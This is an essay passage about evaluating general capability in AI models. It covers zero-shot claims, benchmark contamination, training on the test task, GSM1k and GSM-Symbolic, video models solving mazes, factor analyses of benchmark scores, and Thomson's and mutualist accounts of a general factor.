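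The general factors in mice and primates describe differences within a group, and *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that such a factor doesn't measure how general any one member is. A chimpanzee gets only six trials on the noise task, but a tester can give a model thousands of variations. With enough varied trials, the tester can find out which problems a single model solves and where it starts to fail, without comparing it with any other model.

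## Success on tasks a model was not trained for

The apes and children who took the Primate Cognition Test Battery had never seen its tasks, so practice on those tasks couldn't explain their successes. Some AI researchers make a similar argument about models:

1. A model does well on some task.
2. Nobody trained it for that task.
3. Its success must therefore come from something it learned elsewhere that also works here.
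4. A property that carries over to new tasks in this way is an ability.
5. So the score is evidence of an ability.

If premise 2 is true, the argument answers Chollet's complaint that developers can produce skill by adding training data. But "nobody trained it for that task" can mean that the training data lacked these particular items, this type of task, or anything like the task at all. How general the ability is depends on which is true. A model that was trained to add only two-digit numbers but can also add five-digit numbers has learned something more general than a list of sums. If it could also translate French, it would have learned something far more general, unless its training data included some French.

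### From GPT-2 to CLIP

In 2019, developers usually built a language system by collecting thousands of examples of one task, training the system to imitate them, and testing it on more examples from the same source. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, complained that this produced narrow experts. They trained GPT-2 only to predict text, using about 8 million web pages, and then tested it on other tasks without further training. OpenAI, which built the model, called this the zero-shot setting. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples.

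Radford and colleagues explained the success by pointing out that people often demonstrate tasks in ordinary writing. One page in GPT-2's training data gave the French phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and then its English translation. A model that gets good at predicting such pages has to learn some translation. So by its creators' account, GPT-2 did get some training in translation, although nobody had set out to teach it.

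People can also adapt a test to a model without training the model. OpenAI listed a zero-shot record of 63.24% for GPT-2 on LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage. The previous best was 59.23%. But GPT-2 scored 52.66% until Radford and colleagues looked at its errors and added a filter to rule out words unlikely to end a sentence.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. When its instructions included a few worked examples, GPT-3 sometimes rivaled systems that developers had trained for the task. It often did much worse with an instruction alone (zero-shot). The paper warned that some of the test results were hard to interpret because GPT-3 had been trained on so much of the web.

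A year later, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) extended the idea to images with CLIP, a model that judges how well a caption fits a picture. To make CLIP classify a photograph, a researcher writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "A photo of a goldfish", and takes the one that fits best. The paper proposed zero-shot transfer as a way to measure how well a system learns tasks. It also conceded that some datasets instead test whether a model can cope with a different style of picture. For example, a model that has already learned from many captioned photographs of dogs and trucks isn't doing a new task when it classifies a new collection of them.

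### How often the model had met the answer

By 2024 CLIP was the standard tool for zero-shot image recognition. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) asked how much its success depended on the tested concepts appearing in its training data. They listed 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 tests and counted how often each appeared in both an image and its caption in five training datasets. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them versions of CLIP and the rest image generators.

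Performance rose with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(number of examples)

Each further gain of the same size in accuracy therefore requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. If a model recognizes a bird 40% of the time after 1,000 pictures and 50% after 10,000, it will need 100,000 pictures to reach 60% and a million to reach 70%.

Models might do better on common concepts only because the training data is more likely to contain near-copies of the test images for those concepts. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues took a training set of 200 million images, removed the 50 million most similar to the test images, and tested a model trained on the rest. Its scores were much lower, but they still rose with the logarithm of a concept's count in the training data. The researchers also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog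 and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for more powerful models.

These results refute premise 2 in its strongest sense, since the models had already encountered most of what the tests covered, and did best on what they had encountered most often. But these are tests of naming, and nobody can name a wormsnake without having come across the word. A zoologist who had never heard of one might still recognize it as a snake and work out a good deal about how it lives. The study shows that zero-shot naming mostly measures knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about tasks in which the model has to do something new with familiar things.

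### Training for the test

Training can also prepare a model for a type of test without including any of the test's items. Developers may add question-and-answer data, rewrite text in the format of a test, or choose their training data by which mixture gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It makes scores hard to compare, though they don't consider it cheating.

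They took 56 language models and divided them into those trained before November 2023, about when developers began to report such practices, and those trained later. Newer models might do better simply because their developers used more computing power, so the researchers fitted the formula

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, and 19 on GSM8K.

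Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones much less, which left the two groups only about half a point apart on either test. They also gave the extra training only to copies of the older models. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, much like the lead the newer models had before the extra training.

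Changing the question format gave the clearest evidence about what the newer models had learned. The multiple-choice format presents four options together, and the model picks one. The alternative format presents each option separately, and the model's answer is the one it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points. Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant.

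| Test | Likeliest continuation | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (grade-school questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI-3) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models led on MMLU because they were better at multiple choice, not because they knew more relative to their computing power. They hadn't memorized MMLU either, since the same lead appeared on two other tests as soon as those were made multiple choice. The older models' low scores were therefore misleading too, because many of those models knew answers that they couldn't give in the required format.

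The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. A model doesn't need 600,000 mathematics problems to get used to a format, so the extra training may well have taught the older models some mathematics. If so, the newer models really were better at mathematics, because they had practiced more. Claim 3 can still be true, since skill gained by practice is still skill, but a newer model's score is no longer evidence that it will do well at things it hasn't practiced.

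Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The equivalent for models is to prepare them all equally before testing. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later did this with 61 models in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*.

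Another possible remedy is to use more tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on one benchmark, and that many measurements should give a better estimate than any single one. Averaging scores reduces errors that differ from test to test, such as mistakes in an answer key. But if some models have practiced multiple choice more than others, they will have an advantage on every multiple-choice test, and averaging won't remove it.

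### New problems and altered ones

Developers often search their training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, checking for identical passages, near-copies and paraphrases. This is a sensible precaution against memorization, but it wouldn't show whether a model had practiced multiple-choice questions in general. Outsiders rarely have the access to training data that such a search requires, but they can instead test the model on items it can't have seen.

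Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new word problems, to match GSM8K. It is only informative if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. They asked for problems with a set number of steps, and discarded some so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's. People solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models that came out before GSM8K existed, and so couldn't have memorized it, did about equally well on both sets.

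Because the new problems match GSM8K in difficulty, a lower score on them suggests that a model's GSM8K score was inflated, though not necessarily by memorized items. One of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having seen GSM8K's text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that another system used in its training had passed on the correct reasoning steps. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, but those models' scores barely dropped. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop. Mistral is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of only that model's training data, so Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models learn to reason well enough to solve new problems, whether or not they have seen the old ones.

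In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times, which produced 50 versions of a 100-question test. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range of scores on the altered versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For some models, including GPT-4o, the average drop was negligible.

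Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasize the spread in scores between versions, but luck alone produces a spread of that size. One model's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points and another's by about 15, which they say wouldn't happen with a pupil who understood the mathematics. If a model has an 80% chance of solving any given problem, its scores on a 100-question test will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and across 50 such tests its best and worst scores will typically differ by about 18 points. The expected spread is somewhat smaller here because every version uses the same 100 templates, some of them easy, but a difference of 12 or 15 points is still no sign of fragile reasoning.

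The most striking experiment in "GSM-Symbolic" added an irrelevant remark to each maths problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five and answered 185. Scores fell for every model tested, in one case by over 65%. A defender might reply that pupils learn to expect every number in a word problem to matter, and that the models may have made the same assumption about what the tester wanted. That could explain some of the errors. But Llama 3 8B, a small model, did no better after seeing eight problems that each included such a remark and a correct solution.

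These results are evidence against a broad mathematical ability in many models of 2024. They are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and repeating the experiment with the same problems wouldn't resolve the question. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, and Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so newer models may have been trained on both. A test of this kind needs new problems once its existing ones become public.

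Questions written after a model's training ended avoid this problem for a while. On one such test, GPT-6 Astra did much worse on recent software flaws than on the older ones in ExploitBench, though the recent ones may have been harder. It showed no such drop on the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems that its developer had never seen, so a current model's results on unseen questions can differ sharply between fields.

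### Video models that solve mazes

The most varied recent evidence comes from models that generate video. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, a model made by their employer, Google. They gave it a picture and an instruction, and it produced an eight-second video starting from that picture. To have it solve a maze, they asked for a video of a red circle sliding along the white path to a green circle, and a program checked whether the red circle crossed any walls. They analyzed 18,384 videos covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured more carefully.

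Given ten attempts at each 5×5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes at least once, while Veo 2, released a few months earlier, solved 14%. Both models were less reliable than these figures suggest. If all the mazes are equally hard and a model solves each with probability *p* per attempt, it will solve a share 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ of them within ten attempts, so Veo 3 could reach 78% by succeeding on just 14% of its individual attempts. Still, random movement would rarely get through a maze without hitting a wall, so even that success rate would be an achievement.

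Veo 3 also did fairly well at finding the edges of objects, scoring 0.77 against 0.90 for the best specialized system. But on puzzles that required reflecting or rotating a shape, it did worse than random guessing among three options, which suggests a consistent mistake and not just a lack of skill.

Wiedemer and colleagues say that Veo 3 was neither trained nor adapted for these tasks, but its training videos may have included people solving mazes. Training videos may also explain why Veo 3 was better at picking out the objects in a picture when the instruction called for a green background instead of a white one (0.74 against 0.66), since so many videos use green screens. A language model also rewrites each instruction before Veo 3 receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think that the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. For mazes, they checked that a strong language model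 couldn't reliably find the path from the picture alone.

They count any success in 12 attempts as a sign that the model has the ability, and treat all their scores as lower bounds, since a better instruction might have produced a better result. In a task about completing symmetrical patterns, the best instruction scored 40 points higher than the worst on one set of patterns and 64 points higher on another. A failure may therefore be due to the instruction, but one success in 12 is still weak evidence of a lasting property.

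The study does support the narrower claim that learning to generate video teaches a model skills it can use in many visual tasks. According to *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), other researchers have since used video models to outline organs in CT scans and predict how later scans will look.

### Problems that nobody had solved

No model can have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so contamination can't explain GPT-6 Astra's proofs of two open Erdős conjectures or its part in the new result on pairs of primes.

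Mathematicians also build proofs from known steps, and finding the right ones among countless others is a large part of mathematical ability. The proofs can therefore be evidence of that ability even if, as a skeptic could say, the model put them together from steps already in the literature. A skeptic could also say that some conjectures stay open mainly because few people have worked on them. The proofs are still new, but this is a good reason not to conclude that the model is better than the mathematicians who left those conjectures open.

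These proofs show conclusively that the model can do some mathematics beyond the items it trained on. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed, since it failed on the other 66 conjectures in the set. Although the problems were new, the type of task probably wasn't, because a model that can prove theorems has very likely had a lot of practice at it. By contrast, Veo 3 may have seen mazes similar to the ones it solved, but its developers hadn't prepared it to solve them. The proofs therefore support claim 3, that GPT-6 Astra is good at mathematics, more strongly than any fixed benchmark could, but they don't show that it can plan a building project or judge a legal argument.

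### Whether training in one field helps in another

Developers now train models intensively on particular kinds of work, such as mathematics and code. If that training also made a model better at unrelated tasks, a high score in either field would be some evidence for claim 4, that the model is generally capable.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two extreme possibilities. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs success at seemingly unrelated tasks, so anything that raises it improves a model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve across the board only because customers want many abilities and developers pay for all of them. Both worlds have some precedent. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else, but early large language models learned only to predict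 text and still overtook specialized systems on one language task after another.

Epoch AI finds some evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and tool use, and its models were very good at both but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialized training for particular industries, which would make less sense if skills carried over freely. GPT-6 Astra's results also support this view, since the model improved greatly on FrontierMath Tier 4 but hardly at all on Artificial Analysis' index.

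None of this is strong evidence, because the models being compared differ in many ways at once. Training on mathematics could have helped GPT-6 Astra elsewhere while some other change held it back. A proper experiment would give one of two identical models extra training in mathematics and compare them on unrelated tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. The multiple-choice questions they used to prepare models for MMLU also closed the gap between older and newer models on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. The benefit carried over to tests with different content but the same format.

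Epoch AI also suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and checking whether the models that are strongest in general also do best on it. They should in the deep world, but in the contingent world their general strength should help little. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks would be unusual for it.

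## The common factor in models' benchmark scores

In both of Epoch AI's imagined worlds, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks have little in common. This pattern, called a positive manifold, is the main evidence for claim 4, that a model is generally capable. Researchers agree that it exists, but their estimates of its strength vary. A single quantity accounts for about half of the variation in scores in one analysis and 90% in another, and analyses find between one and eight factors. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in method.

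### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers usually rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't count for more than the rest.

Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If a model's rescaled scores are 1.0 in mathematics, 0.5 in coding and 0.8 in reading, and each weight is 0.58, the model scores 1.33 on this first component. The formula from the animal studies gives the component's share of all the variation. For 17 benchmarks that all correlate 0.73, it is

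(1 + 16 × 0.73) / 17 = 75%

Real correlations differ, so putting their average into the formula gives a minimum, because unequal weights can then work better than equal ones.

Factor analysis divides each benchmark's variation into a part it shares with other benchmarks and a part of its own, such as the effects of luck or an odd format. It tries to explain only the shared part. As with the human tests, if every correlation is 0.73, the common factor accounts for 73% of the variation, however many benchmarks there are. The first component's share is larger because it also takes in some of each benchmark's own variation, which matters most when there are few benchmarks:

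| Benchmarks | Correlation between every pair | First component's share | Common factor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 82% | 73% |
| 17 | 0 | 6% | 0% |
| 17 | 0.73 | 75% | 73% |

The software produces as many components as there are benchmarks, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. Each component's eigenvalue measures how much variation it captures. A component with an eigenvalue of 2 captures as much variation as two benchmarks contribute. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis keeps those with a larger eigenvalue than the matching component from a table of random numbers of the same size. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied both rules to 12 benchmarks and 96 versions of recent models. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, against 1.79 for random numbers, and the second was 0.91, against 1.57, so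 both rules kept only the first component.

### Studies from before 2025

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports what Kearns describes as the first factor analysis of language models' capabilities. They analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and they found three factors, which they called comprehension (33% of the variation), language modeling (31%) and reasoning (17%). The three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, found much the same three factors. But 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, and nine of those 17 were versions of GPT-3, so the effective sample was even smaller than 29.

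Ilić and Gignac used a clustering program to remove near-copies from their much larger collection, which cut it from 3,862 models to 2,680. They then dropped 264 models that had disappeared from the website that hosted the scores and one duplicate entry, which left 2,415. Finally, they treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and names within 20 single-character edits of each other, which reduced the sample to 591. This last rule is crude because it counts any two models of the same size as too similar if their names are shorter than 20 characters, and it can miss close relatives with long, different names. But the larger samples gave very similar results.

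The average correlation among Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests was 0.73, much higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They also reported an omega hierarchical, the share of variation in total scores that the general factor explains, of 0.94. The figure for human batteries is usually in the mid to high 0.80s. However, their other results imply a lower figure if every test counts equally. The variance of a total of 12 scores, each rescaled to a variance of 1, is 12 + 132 × 0.73, or about 108. The general factor's average correlation with a test was 0.81, so it contributes (12 × 0.81)², or about 94. That makes omega about 0.87, which is still very high but no higher than in people.

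The comparison with people is also uneven because most of the 12 tests were closely related. Nine consisted of questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, and the two history tests had a correlation of 0.97. Some tests were far longer than any person could sit through, which reduces the role of luck and raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the first component to test whether AI safety benchmarks measured anything other than general capability. They gave each model a "capabilities score", which was its score on the first component of 12 capability benchmarks. This component accounted for 78% of the variation among 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 71% among 26 models trained further for conversation. For the conversational models, the average correlation between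 benchmarks was 0.675. The formula gives a minimum of 70% for that correlation, so weighting the benchmarks equally would have captured almost as much of the variation.

They then compared the capabilities score with each safety benchmark. MT-Bench, which some developers used to test how well models serve people's preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with the capabilities score. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. A common factor in capability benchmarks can therefore extend to tests that are supposed to measure something else.

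### More recent results

The newer studies include much stronger models, and most still find one large factor. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare models' rankings instead of their scores, and found a median of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only slightly lower, 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI also gives the number of benchmarks as 15, but the formula gives 75% with either number.

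Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models with scores on both tests. Two unrelated rankings of five models would correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so the median is much more reliable than any single correlation.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used results from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation and correlated above 0.76 with every benchmark. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that the first component accounted for 76% of the variation among 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlated at 0.96, so an average of all six nearly counts the same result twice.

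The main exception is *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors, 82% together |
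| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | General factor, 66% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 (conversational) | 12 | 0.68 | First component, 71% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Not given | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Not given | One factor, 75% |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | Not given | First component, 76% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 (ranks) | First component, 79% |

### Why the number of factors varies

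One reason is the choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues included several tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of ordinary text, and these formed their own factor. Training models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning but worse text prediction, which weakened the correlation between the two kinds of test. A study without text-prediction tests could not have found that factor. Maimon and colleagues included summarizing, dialogue and legal questions, which made it easier for separate factors to appear. They also had a language model grade the writing tasks, which may have raised the correlations among those tasks.

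The number of factors also depends on the rule for keeping them. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors cover 85% of the variation. In Zhu's data, parallel analysis keeps one factor, but covering 85% of the variation takes two components, and a criterion that rewards closeness of fit selects four factors. Parallel analysis also indicated one factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, but a one-factor model fitted badly, so they added a narrower factor for reading and knowledge.

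Finding several factors doesn't rule out a large general component. The average correlation of 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' study implies that a first component would account for at least 58% of the variation. They rotated their factors, which spreads the shared variation among them, as with the chimpanzees. The factors also correlated with one another, and the correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51. The data therefore fit both three abilities and one general tendency with three parts.

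Percentages from different studies may also measure different things. Zhu's first component accounts for 79% of all the variation in the 12 benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three factors from the same scores instead, the first accounted for 75% of the variation that the three explained together, but only 65% of all the variation. Someone who compared Zhu's 79% with Ilić and Gignac's 66% might conclude that models had become more uniform since 2024, but Zhu's comparable figure is 65%.

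Missing scores are a further problem, because few models are tested on every benchmark. Zhu started with 548 model versions but could use only the 96 with scores on all 12 benchmarks, which are mostly recent. Epoch AI's analysis of "Claudiness" instead filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. Its first component accounted for only about half of the variation, well below the 75% implied by Epoch AI's table of correlations. The estimated scores may be part of the reason, but nobody has separated their effect from that of using different benchmarks, including some about video, and only models with at least eight scores.

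### How a wide range of models raises the correlations

The models in a study affect the result as much as the tests do, because mixing old and new ones strengthens the correlations. To see by how much, suppose that each generation of models is better than the last at everything. For two benchmarks with the same spread of scores, the correlation across all the models is

*r* = (*B* + ρ*W*) / (*B* + *W*)

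where *B* is the variance between generations, *W* is the variance within a generation, and ρ is the correlation within a generation. Suppose models of one generation have a standard deviation of 10 points, so *W* is 100, and the generations' averages have a standard deviation of 20 points, so *B* is 400. If ρ is just 0.3, the overall correlation is 0.86. Even if ρ is −0.2, so that models good at one test tend to be slightly worse at the other, the overall correlation is 0.76. Differences in size have the same effect if large models beat small ones at everything.

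Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, had a correlation of about 0.50 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size, saying that larger models do better on both tests, which hides a trade-off between them. They caution that the negative correlation is specific to the selected group.

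Age has a strong effect because models have improved so quickly. Another paper by Zhu, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and estimated capability across 757 models. One benchmark in Epoch AI's correlation table covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and the newer of those two would score higher on almost any sensible test. Krakauer's figure of 90% also comes from only 19 models, which differed greatly in strength.

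To reduce the effect of model age, Zhu fitted a line to each benchmark's scores by release date and used only each model's distance above or below it. The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 75% to 60%. The size of this fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one version of each model, the fall was 24 points. A large factor remained, so age does not seem to explain it fully.

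Correlations that come from differences in the models' ages are still real, since a model from 2026 is usually better than one from 2022 at both mathematics and coding. They help in deciding whether to replace an old model. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month needs the correlation within a generation, which may be much lower. It was slightly negative among the five closely matched models in OpenAI's launch tables.

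### What a score on one benchmark predicts

The evidence supports the claim that, among the models researchers have compared, a model's score on one benchmark helps to predict its rank on others, including benchmarks on different subjects. Epoch AI's median rank correlation is 0.73. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, this means that, of two models picked at random, the one that does better on one benchmark also does better on another about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For benchmarks in different categories, the figure is about 75%.

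Several benchmarks together predict much better than one. Zhu predicted models' scores on four benchmarks of practical work, such as professional tasks and banking procedures, each from the average of the other 11 benchmarks. These averages explained 77% of the variation among models not used to fit the predictions. Facts such as release date and size explained 46% on their own, so the scores added a good deal. Replacing the average with three factors raised the figure to 81%, although the average did better with two other prediction methods. The 11 benchmarks always included the other three about practical work, so the experiment doesn't show how well academic tests alone would predict scores on practical work.

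Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test so far, in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They tested each of 65 models on all 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used 55 of the models to estimate how hard each question was and which abilities it drew on. For each of the other 10 models, a program chose 16 questions one at a time, based on the model's earlier answers. From those 16 answers, it predicted the model's accuracy on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. The program modeled a general ability plus several narrower ones, and it did better than a version with only the general ability.

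This is impressive evidence that a little information about a model can predict much of its performance, but the program already had the scores of 55 similar models on all 112 tasks. It could not have made such predictions for a task on which no model had been tested. Krumdick and colleagues also left reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, out of their main analysis, though a preliminary check suggested that the method would work for them too.

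Predictions that are good on average can still be badly wrong about a particular model. On the leaderboard that Sha and Zhao studied, the model with the highest average score across the six benchmarks ranked 441st of 4,576 in mathematics. That is in the top 10%, but a buyer looking for the best mathematics model would have had hundreds of better choices.

Predictions are also less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of test. Haznitrama and colleagues gave 10 models pattern puzzles from a human intelligence test, shown as images, and found almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, a fairly strong link can't be ruled out, but the results show no sign of one. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 openly available models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks, such as recalling digits and ignoring distracting words. The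 scores shared two dimensions instead of one, and the first was closely related to model size. Hou and colleagues had also sorted the tasks into groups familiar from human psychology, such as working memory and social reasoning. A model's scores on other tasks in the same group predicted its score on a given task no more reliably than scores from randomly chosen groups did.

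## What the common factor measures

A common factor in benchmark scores describes how the scores vary together, which can happen for many reasons. It does not prove, as some people think, that models share one general ability and differ in how much of it they have. For example, households that own a dishwasher are also more likely to own a second car and take foreign holidays. A statistician could calculate a common factor from such data, and it would help to predict what else a household owned, but it would mostly reflect income rather than an ability.

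Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the regularity in people's test scores, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would explain it. According to several theories of human intelligence, psychometric g exists but psychological g does not, and each theory suggests a different account of what benchmark scores have in common.

### A factor made of separate skills

Thomson argued in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) that tests can produce Spearman's pattern of correlations even if no factor is common to all of them. Each test may draw on several small factors, and it is enough that different tests share some of these.

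Suppose that models have five separate skills, A to E, and that being good at one gives no hint of how good a model is at the others. A model's score on each test is the sum of its levels in four of the skills:

| Test | Skills it uses |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | A, B, C, D |
| Coding | A, B, C, E |
| Reading | A, B, D, E |
| Law | A, C, D, E |
| Medicine | B, C, D, E |

Thomson gives a formula for the correlation between two such tests. If the skills vary equally from model to model, it is

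*r* = *s* / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of skills that the two tests use, and *s* is the number they share. Every pair of tests in the table shares three skills, so every correlation is 3 / √(4 × 4), or 0.75. That is about as high as the average that Ilić and Gignac found among benchmarks. A single factor that correlates 0.866 with each test reproduces all ten correlations, since 0.866 × 0.866 = 0.75. Yet no skill appears in all five tests. The best estimate of the factor is just the sum of the five skills, and two models can have the same sum with quite different strengths.

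To make his case, Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to imitate 36 boys taking ten tests. Each imaginary boy got 145 dice, of which 109 counted toward only one test each and 36 counted toward two to five. The scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand boys to begin to distinguish his correlations from those of tests that really had a general factor.

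He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability doesn't exist, because he had shown only that Spearman's calculations couldn't settle the question. A bigger sample doesn't necessarily settle it either. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) that a statistical model of this kind can match the correlations of a factor model as closely as anyone likes. He tentatively suggests looking at the pattern of scores instead. If there were only a single factor, an AI model's expected score on one test would determine its expected scores on the rest, whereas AI models in the five-skill example would have lasting strengths and weaknesses. Testers could check this by giving each AI model thousands of items. Lasting strengths would show that a single ability can't explain all the scores, but there could still be a general ability alongside specialized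 ones.

*g a statistical myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fairly objects that Shalizi's argument would be more compelling if he had a believable account of thought that contained nothing like g and still fitted the data. In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed such an account for people, called process overlap theory. In their view, many different tests need the same few processes for controlling attention, as well as more specialized ones, so a weakness in one of the shared processes lowers many scores. Language models could have similar weak points. For example, a model that loses track of long instructions will probably do worse in law, medicine and coding.

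As the correlations get stronger, the overlap explanation conflicts less with the view that the tests measure general abilities. For the tests in the table to correlate at 0.75, they have to share three-quarters of their skills, and each skill appears in four tests out of five. Skills that widely useful are close to being general abilities themselves.

### Skills that help one another

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006). Mental processes may start out unrelated but help one another develop. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, for example, and reading teaches the child more words.

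Suppose a child's vocabulary and reading skills each end up at the level they would have reached alone, plus half the final level of the other. A child who would have reached 60 in vocabulary and 30 in reading ends up with 100 and 80, since 60 + 40 = 100 and 30 + 50 = 80. If the levels that children would have reached alone are unrelated and equally spread, the final levels correlate at 0.8, even though nothing resembling general intelligence produced either skill.

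van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, concluded that if mutualism is right, g is an index with no causal role, and looking for it in genes or the brain is useless. It would be like a share-price index, which summarizes many companies without causing any of them to do well. By the causal standard of validity that Borsboom had helped to set ten years earlier, intelligence tests would not measure g at all.

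Something similar could happen during a model's training if learning to program made it easier to learn mathematics, and vice versa. Benchmark scores from finished models can't show whether this happens, because they measure only how each model performs after training.

### Size, age and training data

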